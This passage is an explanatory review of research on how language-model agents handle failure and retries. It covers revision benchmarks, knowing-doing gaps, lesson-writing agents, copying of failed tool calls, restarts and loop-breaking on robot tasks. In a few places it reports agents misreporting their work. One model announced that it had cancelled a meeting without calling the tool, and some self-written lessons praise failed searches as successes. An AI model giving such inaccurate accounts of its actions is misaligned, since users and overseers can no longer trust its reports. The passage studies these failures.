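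One task was to choose which of four lines of reasoning best explained a given answer to a mathematics question. After revising, four of the five models scored slightly lower, and DeepSeek-R1 rose from 94.8% to 95.3%. People improved from 83% to 88% on average. The other task was to estimate a film reviewer's rating on a scale from 1 to 10. After revision, squared error rose by 5% to 29% for all five models and fell by 18% for people.

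The prompt partly caused the decline on film ratings. Tao and colleagues had asked the models to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which may have encouraged them to change good estimates. When told to revise only if they found a specific error, the models changed their answers much less often, and the decline shrank but didn't disappear.

On the mathematics task, the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could distinguish the two to some extent. But revision may still not raise accuracy, because a model can replace one wrong answer with another, and when most first answers are right, changing a few of them can cancel out the corrections.

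Tao and colleagues then gave the models a bare verdict on whether each answer was correct. GPT-4o's accuracy was 7.4 points higher than when it revised without the verdict. Some of that gain came from leaving correct answers unchanged, which doesn't help in a trial that ends at the first success. The number of wrong answers the models corrected is more relevant to retries.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected after a verdict |
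|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |

A model that ruled out its failed answer and guessed among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time. Mistral and Llama did much worse than that even though they had been told their answers were wrong. The comparison with guessing doesn't show whether the verdict hurt them, because a fresh attempt might have repeated the same wrong answer even more often. The difference between models resembles what Yen and colleagues found in coding, where the same bare verdict helped Sonnet 4.6 a lot and Qwen hardly at all.

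Tao and colleagues argue that the models failed because revision without outside information can't reduce a model's uncertainty about the answer. That seems too strong, since people improved under the same rules, and anyone checking a sum can find a mistake without outside information. The experiments do show that these models gained little from rechecking their answers, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' 2023 findings. Tao and colleagues report the same pattern in GPT-5-series models, but that doesn't settle how the models of late 2026 would do.

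### What carries over to control tasks

Coding and writing benchmarks are more informative about control tasks in which the agent revises code, as in Kumar's robot experiments, than about tasks in which the model chooses each movement. A benchmark with one written answer per attempt can't reveal a failure like Sol's in the car, where the model stated a new rule and then didn't follow it.

Yen and colleagues note that when a benchmark has an agent act in an environment, success depends on planning, using tools and keeping track of what has changed, as well as on using feedback. They designed Seq@K to isolate the use of feedback. A model could therefore have a large iteration gain in coding and still drive badly because it takes 20 seconds to choose a command.

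The feedback also differs, because a failed test shows the output that the program should have produced, but nobody showed the models in the car the steering angle that would have got them through the turn. The closest comparison is with models that were told only whether their answer was right, whose gains ranged from zero to 26 points. The much larger gains with test output or a rubric are a poor basis for predicting how an agent will drive.

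Chance also affects results more in control tasks than in coding, because the same steering command can put a car in slightly different places, while the same program will usually pass or fail the same tests every time. Independent retries may therefore improve results more in control tasks, and an experiment that doesn't include them for comparison would overstate learning more than it would in coding.

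The multiplying effect in the *Continual Learning Exam* applies to a driving course, because a car has to get through each turn to reach the next. On a course with five equally hard turns, an agent that becomes 11% more likely to get through each one will finish about 69% more often. To avoid mistaking this for a large gain in ability, researchers can report the share of the course completed and the success rate at each turn among the attempts that reached it.

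## Checking whether the agent understood the failure and changed its behaviour

An agent doesn't have to understand why it failed in order to improve, and understanding the failure doesn't guarantee improvement. Scores show only whether the agent improved. To check whether it understood the failure and changed its behaviour, someone has to read the transcript and compare what the agent wrote after the failure with what it did next.

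### Four questions about a retry

A reader can ask four questions about each failed attempt and the retry that follows it:

1. Was the diagnosis right? The reader compares the agent's explanation with independent evidence of what went wrong, such as sensor readings, a video or the program's code.
2. Did the stated plan change? The reader compares what the agent said it would do before the failure with what it said afterwards.
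3. Did the actions change? The reader compares the commands in the two attempts and ignores what the agent wrote about them.
4. Did the change cause the better result? A transcript rarely answers this, so the experimenter usually has to run more attempts.

Understanding and behaviour need separate checks, because an agent that diagnoses a failure correctly may not change its actions. In the car experiment, for example, Sol identified the edge of its lane correctly but then still drove straight ahead.

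Suppose an agent controls a small wheeled robot that has to climb a ramp and stop on the platform at the top. The agent sets the robot's direction and speed, and can read the speed of the wheels and the robot's position. This invented transcript covers three attempts:

| Attempt | Commands | Result | What the agent wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward at 0.4 m/s from the foot of the ramp | The robot stopped halfway up, with its wheels still turning at 0.4 m/s | "The motor is too weak for this slope. I will back up and take a run at it." |
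| 2 | Forward at 0.4 m/s from the foot of the ramp | Same as attempt 1 | "The run-up was too short. I will use a longer one and go faster." |
| 3 | Back 1 metre, then forward at 0.8 m/s | The robot reached the platform and stopped | "The run-up made up for the weak motor." |

The agent's diagnosis was wrong throughout. If the motor had been too weak, the wheels would have turned more slowly than the agent requested, but they kept turning at the requested speed, so they must have been slipping. After attempt 2, the agent also blamed the length of its run-up, although it had not taken one.

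The agent's stated plan changed after attempt 1, from driving straight up the ramp to building up speed first, but its actions didn't change until attempt 3. A reader who looked only at the agent's explanations would therefore date the change one attempt too early.

The transcript can't show whether the run-up caused the success. The robot may have been lucky, or its wheels may have scraped the dust off the ramp during the first two attempts. The experimenter can check by restoring the ramp to its original condition and replaying the old and new commands ten times each. If the old commands succeed once and the new ones nine times, the new commands are better. Testing the higher speed and the run-up separately would show which of them helped.

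Replaying fixed commands makes less sense if the agent steers by camera, because it has to react to where the robot is. In that case, the experimenter can give the new strategy to fresh agents and see how often they succeed. Neither test shows that the agent got the idea from its failures. If fresh agents often take a run-up on their first attempt without being told to, this agent might have done so without failing first.

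The wrong diagnosis did no harm on this ramp, but it could on a longer one. An agent that attributes the failure to the motor will probably keep adding speed, while one that identifies the slipping wheels as the cause might look for a drier route.

A successful attempt can also contain a serious mistake. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) points out that an agent may reach its goal after an illegal step, so the experimenters check every plan and action against an environment model that the agent can't see. When the task runs in a simulator, this is a good way to answer some of the questions automatically.

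### Blind coding and agreement between coders

Researchers call this kind of labelling "coding" and the people who do it "coders". A coder who knows that attempt 3 succeeded will probably find the explanation before it more convincing. Blind coding means hiding from coders any information that could influence their labels in this way.

For the ramp, one coder could judge the diagnosis from the failed attempt and the agent's explanation, without seeing the retry. Another could compare the commands from the two attempts without seeing the agent's explanations, the results or which attempt came first. Neither coder should know which model produced the transcript, although an experienced coder will recognise some models by their style.

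The coders also need a rule for what counts as a change. An agent that chooses its actions partly at random will rarely produce the same attempt twice, so small differences mean little. One solution is to mix the real retries with pairs of fresh attempts, neither of which followed a failure. If coders find a "change of strategy" in 30% of the fresh pairs and 35% of the real retries, the agent has probably changed very little.

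Two coders should label the same transcripts independently, so that the experimenter can measure how often they agree. Simple agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two coders each label 90 of 100 retries as "changed" and agree on 86. They would have agreed on about 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

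With observed agreement of 0.86 and chance agreement of 0.82, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The score is this low probably because the coders' instructions are too vague. A high kappa shows that the coders apply the labels consistently, but they can still share a mistake.

Language models now do much of this work. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to label transcripts of people and models playing games. The researchers checked 100 labels for the moment a player recognised a rule, and 97 were correct. They also checked 30 labels for the purpose of an action and found no errors, but a labeller with an error rate of nearly 10% would still get all 30 right about one time in twenty.

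### Knowing and doing in games and bandits

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six games and described a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model knows that an action is bad but takes it anyway. In the paper's examples, from the dungeon game NetHack, models often left the dungeon on the first level, which ends the game immediately, or died from eating rotten food.

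The researchers asked seven models about such mistakes in a separate conversation, then checked whether the same models avoided them while playing. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, and three versions of Llama 3. The table counts partly correct answers as correct.

| Mistake | Models that knew to avoid it | Of those, models that made it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 7 | 5 |
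| Eating too much | 4 | 0 |
| Leaving the dungeon on the first level | 3 | 2 |

The gap is clear for rotten food, but it doesn't explain most of the early exits. Six of the seven models left the dungeon, and four of those six hadn't concluded that they should stay. Every model that knew overeating was dangerous avoided it. Of the three that didn't know, two overate, even though the game's prompt advised against it.

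The models also had to name their next action without first reasoning in writing. A model could answer a direct question correctly but never use that knowledge while playing.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the gap between understanding and behaviour within a single response. They used bandits, which are tasks in which the model repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Here the model chose among coloured buttons 50 times. Each button gave a random reward around its own average, so the model had to balance pressing the best button so far against trying the others.

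The experimenters told Gemma 2 27B to use a standard method, the upper confidence bound. For each button, the model had to calculate

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of times it has pressed that button. The second term is larger for buttons the model has rarely tried, and infinite for buttons it has never tried. The model then had to press the button with the highest value.

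Across 64 bandits, the model's calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed the right button only 21% of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. (Elsewhere in the paper, Schmied and colleagues give slightly different figures, 89% for the correct calculations and 64% for this greedy choice.)

In their sample response, the model gave the untried buttons an infinite value and wrote that they should have high priority. It then claimed that green, which it had already pressed seven times, had the highest value, and chose green. The action matched the model's stated decision, but that decision contradicted its own calculations. In the car, Sol stated the right decision and then acted against it. Both count as a gap between knowing and doing, but checking the model's reasoning before it acts would catch only the bandit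 error.

When the experimenters made Gemma try every button once at the start, it did much better and almost matched the standard method. It could therefore use the evidence in its context fairly well, but on its own it stopped collecting evidence too early. An agent retrying a control task could fail in the same way if it keeps repeating its best attempt with small changes.

Both studies used models that are now old, and Schmied and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized ones. The studies are good evidence that the gap existed, but we can infer little from them about how common it is in the models of late 2026.

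### Learning only from failures

A wrong diagnosis can do more damage if the agent saves it and uses it on other tasks. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write lessons after a task and read them before later ones, while the models' weights stay fixed. The researchers tested ReasoningBank, which stores short memories; SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions; and Evo-Harness, which edits guidance that the harness supplies.

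The experiments used ten models, from the small Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, though not every model ran in every system. The tasks came from four benchmarks: ALFWorld (text-based household tasks), τ²-Bench-Verified (customer service), WebArena-Verified (websites) and WebShop (online shopping).

Each agent started without any lessons and worked through tasks that the same model had already failed three times. It could learn only from further failures, because the software discarded any run that succeeded. Nobody told the agent whether it had succeeded or failed, though it could see ordinary responses such as error messages. SkillOpt was a partial exception because its software kept a new instruction only if it raised the score on a separate set of tasks, but the agent never saw those scores.

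Zhao and colleagues measured two kinds of improvement. After each new lesson, the agent retried the task it had just failed. At intervals, it also attempted a fixed set of unseen tasks, without writing any new lessons.

On the websites, the agents succeeded in 3.5% to 15.4% of the retries, depending on the model and the site. The main results don't include retries without lessons, so we can't tell how many of these tasks the agents would have solved without them.

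On unseen tasks, most agents stayed about the same or got worse. These are some of the results for the websites and the shop:

| Model | System | Unseen tasks | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | ReasoningBank | Reddit site | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | ReasoningBank | Reddit site | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | ReasoningBank | Shop administration site | 47.8% | 47.8% |
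| GPT-5.6 Sol | Evo-Harness | WebShop | 31.1% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | SkillOpt | WebShop | 27.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SkillOpt | WebShop | 21.6% | 32.2% |

The WebShop figures are average scores rather than success rates. The Reddit site had only 27 unseen tasks, so Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's decline amounts to two tasks and could easily be due to chance. But the lack of improvement also appeared on the other benchmarks, and it persisted when Zhao and colleagues gave three of the models 800 household tasks to learn from. Qwen3.5-27B's gain on WebShop shows that an agent can sometimes learn something general from failures alone.

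### What was wrong with the lessons

For Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol, Zhao and colleagues had three people compare lessons with the failed runs they were drawn from. The reviewers looked for four kinds of error, and one lesson could contain several.

| Error | Example | Share of reviewed updates |
|---|---|---|
| Treating part of the failure as a success | Recommending a search that had used up most of the available steps | 19.7% to 43.8% |
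| Blaming the wrong cause, or missing the real one | Taking the filters on the wrong web page as proof that it was the right page | 24.6% to 53.2% |
| Distorting a correct observation | Turning "go back before a new search" into "always go back" | 19.5% to 35.1% |
| Giving harmful advice | Telling agents to hand a customer to a person after three failed explanations | 23.0% to 43.2% |

The ranges cover all models, systems and benchmarks. With the same system, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the wrong cause less often than Qwen3.5-27B on all three benchmarks where both ran (24.6% versus 32.4% on WebShop, for example). But each model had its own set of difficult tasks, so they weren't diagnosing the same failures.

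Zhao and colleagues don't report how many lessons the reviewers read or how often they agreed. The percentages for customer service fit samples of about 40 (39.0%, for example, is 16 of 41). If the samples were that small, each percentage has a margin of error of about 15 points, so small differences between the rates mean very little.

The search in the first row comes from a household task in which the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent most of its 30 steps opening all ten drawers, then found the statue on the first shelf. It left the statue there and looked for the lamp until it ran out of steps. In its lesson, the agent praised the orderly search for "successfully" finding the statue and told future agents to finish one type of container before starting another. The agent didn't know it had failed, which may explain part of this error. But it never found the lamp,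 so it could have worked out that something had gone wrong.

The harmful advice in the last row came from a telephone support task. In two later tasks, agents read the advice and transferred the customer to a human while there were still useful repairs to try. In one of them, the agent had confused the customer by asking them to find menu items that didn't exist. The transcripts clearly show that the advice changed the agents' actions, but they can't establish that it caused the failures because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, nobody reran the tasks without it.

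### Correct lessons and successful examples

Zhao and colleagues tested whether better diagnosis would help by keeping only the lessons that people had verified as correct, in five combinations of model, system and benchmark. Success on the original failed tasks rose modestly in all five. On unseen tasks, the final score was no better than without any lessons in four of the five.

Errors in the lessons therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers read the correct lessons and found that many applied only to particular steps or conditions of the original task. A lesson such as "the statue is on the first shelf" would be useless in another house, even if it was accurate in the original one. In the car, Fable's correction about one line of cones had the same limitation.

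Zhao and colleagues then changed what Qwen3.5-27B could learn from. Its performance on unseen tasks improved only slightly when it received the verifier's verdict and detailed feedback, or when it could return to a failed task and investigate for ten more turns. Learning from successful runs helped considerably more, and a mixture of successes and failures usually helped somewhat less than successes alone.

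One explanation is that a successful run contains a complete procedure that works, whereas a failed run may rule out only one of many possible mistakes. This seems plausible, but the successful runs also came from different tasks than the failed ones. The model had solved the first set of tasks in all three attempts and failed the second set in all three. Perhaps lessons from easy tasks are more useful on a typical unseen task. A better test would compare successful and failed runs on the same tasks.

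These results also concern lessons that an agent carries to a new context. An agent that retries within a session can still read the whole failed attempt, so it may notice that its summary was wrong. A narrow lesson may also be enough, because the agent is solving the same task again. The study is therefore stronger evidence against transfer to new tasks than against learning between attempts at one task.

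### People and models in unfamiliar games

Liu and colleagues give some idea of how people recover from mistakes. They asked paid participants to think aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The recordings cover 144 completed games by 64 people. To compare errors, the researchers also used 119 completed games by Claude and GPT models in three specialised harnesses.

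In one game, a participant thought a shape's length could change only after the shape entered another one. The participant later found that clicking the shape's white end was enough, and withdrew the earlier explanation. This is unusually good evidence because the recording includes the wrong belief, the action that disproved it and the correction.

| Kind of error | Corrected by people | Corrected by models |
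|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about a rule | 11 of 15 (73%) | 451 of 593 (76%) |
| Failed attempt to reach a goal or subgoal | 916 of 1,002 (91%) | 728 of 822 (89%) |
| Wrong input, such as a misplaced click | 134 of 136 (99%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

A "failed attempt" here is a failed try at a goal within a game, so these figures mostly measure correction during a run rather than between runs. Liu and colleagues report an accuracy check for the labels of rule recognition but not for the labels of recovery.

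The comparison included only games that ended in success, for people and models alike, so the similar percentages don't show that models recover as well as people. A player who finishes a game must have got past every failure that blocked the way, so the recovery rate will be high almost regardless of ability. A player who finishes nine games out of ten and a player who finishes only one could both recover from 90% of their failures in the games they finish. A fair comparison would also have to include the players who gave up or got stuck.

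The number of wrong beliefs is also hard to compare. The models had about five per game and people had one in every ten games, but models write their beliefs down in notes and code, while people often leave theirs unsaid, even when asked to think aloud.

Models' transcripts can be incomplete too. GPT-6 Astra's public records from ARC-AGI-3's standard harness showed that it had recognised 78% of the main rules in the levels it reached. In a harness that preserved more of its reasoning between calls, the figure was only 41%, although Astra finished more games. It probably understood many rules that never appeared in the public record, so a rule's absence from a transcript doesn't show that the agent failed to understand it.

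An agent can also lose a correct understanding. In the standard harness, Astra later abandoned or contradicted 55 of the 221 rules it had recognised, compared with 4 of 132 in the other harness. This comparison is uncertain because the records differ in what they include, but a correct explanation after one failure clearly doesn't guarantee that the agent will still use it several attempts later.

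## Why agents repeat failed actions, and which context reduces it

Agents sometimes repeat an action immediately after seeing it fail. In Yen and colleagues' coding tests, nearly half of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the program that had just failed. After a failure, the harness usually adds both the failed action and the error message to the context. The error message should make a repeat less likely, but language models tend to copy what is in their context, which includes the failed action.

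A model copies text one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Text often repeats itself, so models learn in training to find an earlier passage that matches what they are writing and to continue in the same way. Suppose an agent calls a tool named "find_contacts" when the real name is "find_contact". The harness adds the call and the error to the context, then prompts the model for another call. Once the agent has written the first few letters, they match the failed call, so the rest of that call becomes a likely continuation. The error message should counteract this if the model understands it. If the second call fails in the same way, the context then contains two copies of the mistake.

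### Corrective gain

*Feedback That Backfires* introduces a way to measure which influence is stronger. Let C be the context before the failure and a the action that fails. The corrective gain is

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, error)

where each P is the probability that the model writes exactly that action, and the second context also contains the failed action and its error message. If the gain is positive, the failure made a repeat less likely. If the probability of the action rises from 10% to 30%, the gain is about −1.1, using natural logarithms.

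To separate copying from the effect of the message, the experimenter also tested a neutral reply, which acknowledged the call but gave no result. This splits the change into two terms:

Copying term = log P(a | C, a, neutral) − log P(a | C)

Meaning term = log P(a | C, a, error) − log P(a | C, a, neutral)

They add up to −G. Suppose the probability in the example is 40% after the neutral reply. Copying then raises the log-probability by 1.39 and the error message lowers it by 0.29, for a net rise of 1.10.

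### Results from six small models

The experimenter tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In the main environment, a simulated office, agents called tools to look up contacts, write files or schedule meetings. Each failed call was a correct call with one deliberate mistake, such as a missing argument, so every model faced the same kinds of failure. The table shows the probability of the failed call among four candidates, which also include the correct call and two other wrong ones. The last column shows how often a model would repeat the failed call exactly if it always chose the most likely token (greedy decoding).

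| Model | Probability before the failure | Probability after it | Exact repeats after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

The average probability of repeating the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Exact repeats rose from 0% to 19%, but nearly all of them came from the SmolLM2 models. The other three models would usually have written something else, even though the failed call had become much more likely.

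Copying accounted for 83% of the effect on tool calls. The error message accounted for the rest by making a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it included the tool name and argument again. In a second environment, where three of the models repaired short Python programs, the real error messages made repeats slightly less likely, but the opposite effect of copying was far stronger. The corrective gain was about −1 per token in both environments, so the odds of each token in the failed action nearly tripled.

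Copying also made the correct call more likely, because that call shares most of its text with the failed one, but the probability of the failed call rose much more.

In further tests on two of the models, making the error message shorter or more detailed made no measurable difference. Quoting the failed call in the message made a repeat more likely, and so did letting the same call fail two or three times. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that mistakes had a similar cumulative effect in larger open-weight models, whose performance fell by 10 to 42% after one mistake in the context and by 24 to 62% after five. The experimenters chose the mistakes at random from multiple-choice options, so models can get stuck even on errors they would rarely have made themselves.

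### Whether larger models do the same

In the SmolLM2 family, the corrective gain rose with model size, from −23.9 in the smallest to −13.9 in the largest. The copying term fell by nearly half, while the meaning term barely changed, so the larger models copied less but didn't make better use of the error message. This trend comes from one family, because the study included only one size of each of the other models.

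A line fitted to the corrective gain of all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can move that point as low as 20 billion or as high as 79 billion. *Feedback That Backfires* rightly rejects the 37.6 billion figure as a prediction. The largest model it tested is far smaller than the models companies use in agents, and the results can't show whether frontier models have a negative corrective gain.

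The best evidence on larger models comes from reasoning problems rather than agents' actions. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models problems with one or two incorrect solutions in the context and told them to check those solutions before writing their own. These are averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems:

| Model | No earlier solution | One incorrect solution | Change in points |
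|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | −15.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | −13.9 |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | −2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | −1.7 |

The two strongest models lost very little accuracy. But the incorrect solutions came from weaker open-weight models, and GPT-5 might find its own mistakes harder to reject. The open-weight models usually lost accuracy even when they were told that the solution was wrong and warned not to copy it. In a number puzzle, their new answers were also closer in structure to the wrong answer than answers written without it.

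Reasoning before answering may matter more than model size. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in their earlier answers. Models that answered immediately made more mistakes when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reasoned first were unaffected. Cheng and colleagues' models also reasoned first, yet most of them did worse. This may be because a model can easily redo an addition, whereas a complete wrong solution suggests a whole approach to the problem.

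### Four remedies for repetition

If copying causes most of the repetition, changing the error message won't help much, but removing or blocking the failed action should. *Feedback That Backfires* compares four remedies:

- **Description:** the harness replaces the failed call with a note such as "an argument was badly formatted".
- **Ban:** the software prevents the model from generating the exact text of a call that has failed.
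- **Instruction:** the prompt tells the agent not to repeat a failed call.
- **Clean restart:** the harness deletes the failed call and its error message.

In tests on all six models, replacing the failed call with a description of the error removed 76% of the rise in the call's log-probability. On two models, a note saying only that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call rather than from how the error was described. The instruction had no measurable effect on the probability of a repeat.

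The experimenter then let one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, act freely on 24 tasks, with up to six steps per task and greedy decoding.

| After a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed call and error stay (standard) | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Standard with instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Standard with ban | 42% | 8% | 12% |
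| Description with ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Clean restart | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The ban clearly reduced repetition, and the description probably did too, but neither helped the agent solve more tasks. In one run under the ban, the model kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, which made the call technically different but no better. Preventing repeats also can't fix the model's failure to call a tool, which accounted for about 18% of its actions across the experiment. For example, it announced that it had cancelled a meeting without calling the tool to do so.

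The effect of the instruction is harder to explain. With it, the agent solved 14 tasks instead of 10, but the reduction in repeats could easily have been due to chance. The instruction may have made the agent more careful in general. The test used one very small model and 24 tasks, so the result is a reason to try the instruction but not to rely on it.

The clean restart raised exact repeats by a factor of 2.6, because deleting a failure returned the agent to the context that had produced it. With greedy decoding, the same context always produces the same action. The agent could therefore solve a task only if none of its calls failed, which is probably how it solved 8 tasks. The other 16 all ended in loops. With the standard harness, the agent solved 10 tasks, so seeing its failures seems to have helped this model solve only two more.

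This was also a small-scale restart, because the harness deleted one failed call at a time and kept the successful steps before it. Restarting the whole attempt would cause the same problem if the agent were deterministic and the task started in exactly the same state.

### Restarting with or without the earlier work

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026), which introduced the context-contamination model, recommends clearing the context before every retry. This advice follows directly from the model's assumption that a failure in the context lowers the chance of success, so we can't use it to determine when that assumption is true.

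Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tested restarts on real software problems with larger models. A small monitoring model read each run as it happened and stopped it if it seemed likely to fail. The agent then started again without the old transcript. In one version, a cold restart, it got nothing from the stopped run. In the other, the old code edits were not applied at the start, but the agent could inspect them and choose whether to apply them. The prompt described these edits as an unverified lead.

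The table shows the share of problems solved when Wang and colleagues set the monitor to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded.

| Model | No monitor or restart | Cold restart | Restart with old edits available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% |

For Qwen3.6-27B, cold restarts barely changed the success rate because their gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The monitor stopped 38.8% of the runs. Of all runs, about 22.8% were stopped correctly, because they would have failed, and 16.0% were stopped by mistake. Cold restarts rescued about a fifth of the stopped runs that would have failed, a gain of 4.6 percentage points, but lost more than a quarter of those that would have succeeded, a loss of 4.4 points.

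With the old edits available, the agent gained 6.6 points and lost 1.4. About 3 points of its 5-point lead over the cold restart therefore came from losing fewer successful runs to false alarms. An agent that retries after a verifier has confirmed a failure has no successful run to lose. For such an agent, these figures suggest that keeping the edits would help by about 2 points, and the cold restart would look much better than it does in the table.

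Two points equal only two of the 100 test problems, although the researchers averaged over five runs of each. Keeping the edits also used 43.8% more tokens than ordinary runs, compared with 18.2% more for the cold restart, partly because the harness let a stopped agent finish its current edits.

Wang and colleagues chose code edits over a written summary because they had noticed that long summaries kept the new attempt close to the old reasoning. Their comparison doesn't include a retry with the full transcript, so it can't show whether removing the transcript helped. It does show that a harness can clear the agent's context and still keep useful work. The old code also stays out of the context until the agent requests it, which should limit copying.

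### Showing lessons only when they apply

A harness can also keep lessons from earlier failures outside the context and show them only when the agent needs them. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the agent's last five steps for problems such as loops or claims that the agent's observations don't support. When the system finds a problem, it shows the agent a diagnosis and up to five lessons from similar failures. It then reads the next ten steps and saves a new lesson only if the agent seems to have recovered.

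A lesson such as "broaden the search if it keeps returning nothing" is useful when a search is failing, but it can distract an agent that has already found what it needs. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples from WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent with several recovery rules in its context found a matching product, then kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

One experiment tested the effect of timing by giving Qwen3.5-9B the same fixed set of lessons in two ways. When the agent saw a lesson only after a failure that matched it, its average reward on 50 shopping tasks was 0.364. When the full set was also in its context throughout, the average reward fell to 0.296. On a set of web tasks, the average share of steps completed fell from 65.1% to 59.9%. The relevant lessons still appeared after each failure in both versions, so the extra exposure probably lowered the scores.

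Ji and colleagues also copied the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry was about to intervene, then continued each run with and without the intervention. The agent recovered from the immediate problem 60.5% of the time with the intervention and 33.5% without it. Its final score was better with the intervention in 74 pairs, worse in 25 and the same in 101. This is good evidence that the intervention worked, because both runs in each pair started from the same failure. It doesn't show how much the lessons contributed, since the agent also received a diagnosis and general advice. The same model judged whether the agent had recovered, though people agreed with 81.8% of the judgments they checked.

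Unnecessary interventions lowered the agent's reward. Without the check on whether the agent needed help, its average shopping reward was 0.136, compared with 0.170 when it got no help. The complete system also outperformed similar systems with the larger GPT-OSS-120B, but Ji and colleagues didn't test it on a frontier model.

### Loops on a mechanical puzzle

Physical tasks can make loops worse, because a failed movement may change nothing. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) studied this with a puzzle of four moving parts. Each part has two positions, and some parts block others. The agent must find out which parts block which and then move a particular part. If it pushes a blocked part, nothing moves, so the next observation gives it no new reason to try something else.

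OpenAI's o1 controlled a real robot arm and solved the puzzle in eight of ten trials with each of three kinds of input: colour images, images with depth, and an exact description of the parts' positions. All eight successes came within 11 steps with colour images and within 15 with the exact description. With only ten trials each, this difference could easily be chance, but it led Zenkri and Brock to ask whether mistakes in perception were helping.

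A simulation with GPT-4o tested the idea. After each action, the software sometimes reported the opposite of what had happened. With accurate reports, the agent solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded 2.85 times as often, in about two thirds of trials. The share of trials containing a repeated sequence of three or more actions also fell by roughly a quarter, from about 80%.

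GPT-4o did much better when 40% of the reports on whether a part had moved were false than when all of them were true. Reports that are false 40% of the time contain very little information, since at 50% they would contain none, so the agent must have been using accurate feedback very badly. Comparing it with an agent that pushed parts at random would show whether GPT-4o learned anything from the reports.

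Zenkri and Brock think false reports helped by breaking loops. This fits the small-model results, because a false report changes the context without adding another copy of the same failed push and its outcome. But the link between loops and success is a correlation. Trials in which the agent solved the puzzle sooner may have had fewer loops because there was less time for one to form. Both models are also now old.

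To stop a robot from looping, a harness could give the agent a list of the parts it has already pushed from the current arrangement, or choose an untried one for it. Either would change what happens next without giving the agent false observations, which nobody should do to stop a loop.

### What to keep before a retry

A clean restart can help only if the next attempt can differ from the last one. Greedy decoding from an identical starting state produces the same attempt again. Random sampling allows a different attempt, but a lower temperature can make one less likely. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to the failed action and 40% to a better one, and the choice depends on a single token. At a temperature of 1, which leaves these probabilities unchanged, it repeats the failed action 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, the ratio between the two probabilities rises from 1.5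 to 1.5^5, or about 7.6, so it repeats the failed action 88% of the time. In control tasks, camera images and motor errors also add variation, but a slightly different picture of a cup can still lead to the same bad grasp.

With enough randomness in sampling, restarting can become better than keeping the history. If the six small models had sampled from the four candidate calls, they would have repeated the failed one 6% of the time from a clean context and 54% of the time with the failure recorded. The 6% is probably too low for real failures, because the experimenter wrote these calls and the models would rarely have written them, whereas an agent's own failed call is one it was likely to write. Still, Verma's small model sampled its retries and solved more programming tasks when it couldn't see its failed program.

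Keeping the history is a better starting point for large models that reason before acting. They seem to lose little from seeing a wrong answer, and some gain a lot from feedback, as Sonnet 4.6 did in Yen and colleagues' coding tests. This evidence comes mainly from mathematics and programming, so anyone controlling a robot with such a model should still check for repeated commands.

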